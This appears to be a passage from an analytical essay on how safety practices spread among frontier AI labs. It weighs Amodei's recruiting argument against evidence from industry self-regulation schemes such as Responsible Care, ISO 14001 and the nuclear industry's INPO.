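In his November essay, Amodei says that recruiting helps spread good practices between companies. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. When they accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was why they chose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

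The mechanism is plausible because labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. In the payoff table for two labs, a recruit who joins the safer lab is part of the premium m, and the rival loses that recruit. A premium taken from a rival in this way can make caution the better choice for a lab.

Competition for recruits can't explain the case in this section, at least not in the form Amodei describes, because nobody could have turned down OpenAI over a pledge that was a few hours old. Altman may have expected to lose recruits if he didn't match it, perhaps because of past experience with Amodei's recruits. But that is a guess about his thinking, and a wish to avoid bad headlines would have led him to make the same brief promise just as quickly.

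Mowshowitz mostly likes the mechanism but sees a weakness. Candidates know that Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, so they may say they care about X to get the job. This can then lead the rival to overestimate how much X matters to recruits. He worries that this could set off a cascade in which everyone claims to care about X because they think others do.

Amodei's request makes this worse. A recruit who tells OpenAI about X is passing on a message Amodei asked for, and may have left out the salary, the colleagues or the shares. Amodei also hears mainly from people who accepted his offers, so his sample would miss someone who preferred OpenAI because it was less cautious. A false impression might spread good practice as well as a true one, but only until the rival adopts X and finds that it still loses the same people.

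A proper test would need to establish, for each practice, when Anthropic adopted it, how many recruits mentioned it to each rival, when each rival adopted it, and what the rival's managers said about it in between. It would also help if a neutral researcher asked people with offers from two labs why they chose one, before Amodei had spoken to them. If the claim is right, a rival that lost many recruits over a practice should adopt it sooner than a rival that lost few, and practices that recruits never mention should spread more slowly.

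Even this comparison could be misleading, because researchers at all the labs may want the same things. A practice that attracts recruits to Anthropic may also have supporters inside OpenAI who would have persuaded the company to adopt it anyway.

Anthropic could avoid that problem with a simple experiment in which it lists practices, chooses half at random, and has Amodei ask recruits to mention only those. Suppose there were ten practices, and rivals later adopted four of the five that recruits mentioned and one of the other five. If the messages had no effect, a split at least this favourable would happen by chance about 10% of the time. With 20 practices and the same proportions (eight of ten against two of ten), the probability would be about 1%. Anthropic may not have 20 suitable practices, and it might not want to keep quiet about half of them, so a convincing test would take years.

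Amodei concedes that a leading lab also speeds up the whole field, so a lab could spread good practices and still make the world less safe. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That figure doesn't show how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, which would need to be weighed against the practices they copied from it. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are hard to see from outside. Amodei's list of sacrifices is therefore an incomplete record of what the strategy has achieved.

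### Labs as each other's testers

A lab could also learn about a rival's safety by testing the rival's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's public models in 2025. A competitor has the skill to find faults and good reason to look hard for them. But a lab wouldn't want to show a competitor its training methods, so a rival's tests are likely to cover only how the finished model behaves. Embedded evaluators can also study how the lab trained the model, because they don't build competing models.

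By September 2026, OpenAI's chief lobbyist was saying that the company discussed safety with Anthropic and Google, but discussing safety requires much less trust than granting access to unreleased models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, socially and legally, and that past attempts at a private programme between labs have run into difficulty. Cotra works at METR and often talks to lab researchers who read other companies' papers and risk reports to learn how they handle problems such as monitoring. She thinks competitors learn about one another's work mainly through publications, though these rarely contain enough detail for another lab to replicate the work.

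If she is right, redactions remove the practical details another lab would need to copy a good safeguard, in addition to making an evaluator's report hard to check. Some of those details could also help a competitor build more capable models, which is the reason McCandlish gave for withholding so much. Labs could probably publish more about monitoring and incident response than about training methods, since knowing how Anthropic monitors its agents would speed up a competitor less than knowing how it trains them.

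## How governance practices spread in other industries

The evidence from frontier AI covers about three years and a dozen companies. Researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of firms in other industries, sometimes over more than a decade. They can say more about how quickly a practice spreads, whether it changes what firms do, and what keeps it in force.

### Takeover defences in the 1980s

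In the 1980s, many American companies feared hostile takeovers, in which a buyer bypasses the managers and makes its offer directly to shareholders. Some boards adopted a poison pill, which makes a takeover far more expensive, typically by letting all other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once the hostile buyer's stake passes a set level. Some boards also gave executives golden parachutes, contracts that pay them a large sum if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

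*Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) compares how poison pills and golden parachutes spread between companies. Poison pills spread quickly through directors who sat on more than one board, while golden parachutes spread slowly, mostly between companies in the same geographic area.

Poison pills spread faster than golden parachutes partly because they passed between companies that shared directors. Those companies were all over the country, so a pill in New York could reach a Californian board in a single step. A practice that passes only between neighbouring companies takes much longer to cross the country. Davis and Greve also argue that a company takes its role models and its standards of what is appropriate from its contacts. That could matter more for parachutes, which pay executives personally, because a board may want respected local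 companies to accept them first.

Poison pills cost little to adopt and helped managers keep their jobs, so they could spread whether or not they were good for shareholders. Fast adoption of a practice among AI labs would likewise be weak evidence that it improves safety.

Shared directors no longer seem to spread governance practices between companies. Chu and Davis (2016) found that a company's ties to earlier adopters have stopped explaining which practices it adopts. Few directors now sit on many boards. American antitrust law also largely bars competitors from sharing directors, so rival AI labs could hardly spread practices this way. Their nearest equivalents to shared directors are evaluators that work with several labs, such as METR, and researchers who move between labs.

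### A chemical industry programme without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

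The Chemical Manufacturers Association had little power to enforce its Responsible Care programme. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish one another. The association could expel a company, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that it had never done so for failing to meet the programme's requirements. The pollution code called for continuing reductions but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

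King and Lenox used government data on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, then scored every factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

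Members of the programme improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap could have been due to chance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years studied. After the Responsible Care programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, by drawing public attention to the firms outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

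King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into Responsible Care or clean firms out of it. Economists would expect a programme without penalties to attract weak performers, because they can use its reputation to hide their poor performance without improving. Members were dirtier than other firms of similar size and type, but many had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed, so it can't have attracted them. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, which fits the theory better, but so were the firms that left.

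### Later tests of Responsible Care

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and accounted for the fact that firms chose whether to join, partly by using the characteristics of each firm's other plants.

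The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

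One explanation for the two results is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and the whole industry's reputation, whereas routine pollution mostly harms neighbours who may not notice it. Companies would then take the safety rules more seriously than the pollution rules. If AI labs behave the same way, they will cooperate better on preventing spectacular incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, than on preventing harms that build up slowly and are hard to trace to one company.

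Critics often blamed Responsible Care's failings on its lack of outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the association had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares 1,460 facilities before and after this change and reports no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and it didn't test whether certification reduced pollution. The result is still evidence against assuming that an outside auditor will fix a weak programme.

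### An environmental standard with outside audits

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is an international standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it requires procedures but doesn't set a limit on pollution. A company can declare that it meets the standard, but certification usually requires an outside audit, which the factory must repeat every year. Setting up the procedures and passing the first audit can cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per factory.

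Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, asked whether certification helped factories obey American clean air rules. Their sample had 3,709 factories, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. Because factories choose whether to join, certified ones might do better simply because they were already better run. Potoski and Prakash dealt with this in two steps:

1. They estimated each factory's chance of joining from its size, emissions, inspections, past violations and surroundings.
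2. They compared how long factories were out of compliance in 2000 and 2001, adjusting for their past records and for hidden differences between factories that joined and those that didn't.

This method works best with a factor that affects whether a factory joins but doesn't otherwise affect its compliance. Potoski and Prakash used the amount of toxic emissions, reasoning that the law mostly sets requirements for equipment and reporting, not limits on emissions. The assumption is debatable, since a factory with high emissions may have more equipment and so more ways to break the rules. They say their results hold without this assumption, but the correction then relies more on assumptions about the statistical distribution of the hidden differences.

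Certified factories were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. After the adjustments, the estimated benefit of certification grew to more than 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year. This implies that the certified factories would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification, much more than the rest. That is plausible, because factories with middling records were the most likely to join, but most of the estimated benefit depends on this 19% figure, which nobody could observe.

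The study also counted a factory as out of compliance if it broke the procedural rules of its operating permit. Better paperwork could therefore explain part of the improvement. Prakash and Potoski report in a later book that certified factories also pollute less, though a test by other researchers would be more convincing.

Potoski and Prakash think outside audits may explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. Plant managers and regulators repeatedly told them that audits discouraged companies from doing nothing after they joined. But the studies of the two programmes measured different things, and the later result on certification in the chemical industry makes audits look less decisive.

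### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 threatened every company that ran an American nuclear plant. They responded by creating and funding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) hired people who knew the work. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record. Its inspectors include experienced plant operators, who know where to look for trouble. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, INPO is unusually effective because it deals with workers, managers and senior executives separately.

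INPO also gives operators several reasons to listen. Ellis, one of its former heads, lists numerical grades, follow-up visits, pressure from the rest of the industry and effects on insurance rates. The grades are confidential, but chief executives take part in the process, so a poor grade can embarrass a company in front of its peers.

Shared liability gives the operators a direct financial interest in one another's plants. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, explains that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, effectively made American nuclear plants insure each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

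People who admire INPO disagree about how much its success depends on the government. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits active chief executives and tough private reviews rather than federal authority. King and Lenox cite Rees for a different view, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of an operator. The commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

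Rees's explanation is more convincing. An operator has much more reason to accept private criticism when the critic can call in an agency with the power to close the plant, even if this almost never happens.

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than its reputation suggests. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. These figures measure reliability, which is related to safety but not the same. INPO covered every operator, so researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. Operators also had commercial reasons to improve, because a reactor that seldom breaks down sells more electricity. Safety and commercial performance may therefore have improved together in nuclear power, but researchers can't tell from these figures how much INPO contributed.

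### Five features of the schemes

Companies couldn't join or leave a scheme for takeover defences, so this table compares the other three cases with frontier AI:

| | Responsible Care | ISO 14001 | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Members of the trade association, which were dirtier than average | Factories willing to pay, especially those with middling records | Every US nuclear operator | Twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese |
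| Who checks | The company itself, then outside certifiers from 2005 | Outside auditors, every year | INPO's inspectors and staff from other plants | Mostly the company itself, with some outside evaluators |
| What exclusion costs | Membership of the trade association | A certificate that regulators and some customers value | Insurance, and so in practice the ability to operate | Reputation, since no industry body can shut a lab out |
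| Does one firm's accident harm all? | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Only slightly, since members come from many industries | Yes, through reputation and shared liability | Partly |
| Is there a regulator behind it? | Not for the programme itself | Yes for the law, but not for the standard | Yes, with the power to close a plant | Yes, in some places, mainly with the power to fine |

Three schemes are too few to show which feature matters most. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says effective schemes have a threat behind them, from campaigners or possible government regulation, as well as impartial checks and a forum for writing new rules. INPO fits this description well, but Responsible Care had only the forum in its early years.

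Frontier AI differs most from the nuclear industry under INPO in how little a company loses by being excluded. A lab that refuses embedded evaluators can still train models, buy insurance and sell to the public. Governments could change this by making inspection a condition of release, and insurers or large customers could change it by refusing to deal with uninspected labs. An industry inspection body could then withhold an approval that labs value.

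The fourth feature is in tension with the case for a race to the top. Chemical companies and nuclear operators worried about one another's conduct because the public blamed them all for one company's accident. A race to the top depends on customers and recruits being able to tell labs apart, so that a careful lab gains when a rival fails. As the public gets better at telling labs apart, each lab has more reason to be safe but less reason to help its competitors. Shared liability could preserve the incentive to help, because a careful lab would still have to pay for a careless one's disaster.

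INPO's confidentiality is also a risky model for AI. Operators can be frank with its inspectors because the public won't see the grades. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does its own inspections, so the public doesn't depend on INPO alone. If AI labs reviewed one another in private and no agency had comparable access, outsiders couldn't tell a tough review from a friendly one. The right to publish, which METR has at Anthropic, partly makes up for the lack of such an agency.

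### Where the comparison fails

Frontier AI has far fewer firms than the chemical industry, which should make cooperation easier. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value a shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share toward it. Anthropic's early safety framework and its spending on evaluators could be examples. But with so few firms, each one that stays out matters more. A pollution programme can achieve most of its aims without one mid-sized chemical company, whereas a single careless lab could cause the catastrophe the others were trying to prevent.

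The small number of AI labs also makes the schemes harder to evaluate. King and Lenox had data on 1,500 firms and a public record of emissions that predated Responsible Care, and they still couldn't settle whether the programme had done harm. They write that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent record of how often each lab's systems fail, though the incident reports that new laws require could become one if companies report on the same basis.

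AI technology also changes much faster. An experienced nuclear inspector can recognise a fault seen at another plant, but an AI evaluator may be examining a system unlike any used before. Reform may come too late as well. The chemical industry didn't require outside certification of every member until 16 years after it launched Responsible Care. If frontier labs took as long after Anthropic's first policy, they would require it in 2039.

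The most important difference between nuclear power and AI is probably the prize for being first. King and Lenox point out that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so an operator could share a better safety procedure without losing customers to the company that copied it. Wolak and Taylor argue that changes in the electricity industry have since created new conflicts between public safety and firms' finances, and that nuclear safety regulation may need to change. AI labs have had this conflict from the start. A nuclear operator that closes a reactor for a month for repairs loses a month's sales, but a lab that stops training for a month may also lose its lead, along with the customers, investors and researchers who came because of it.
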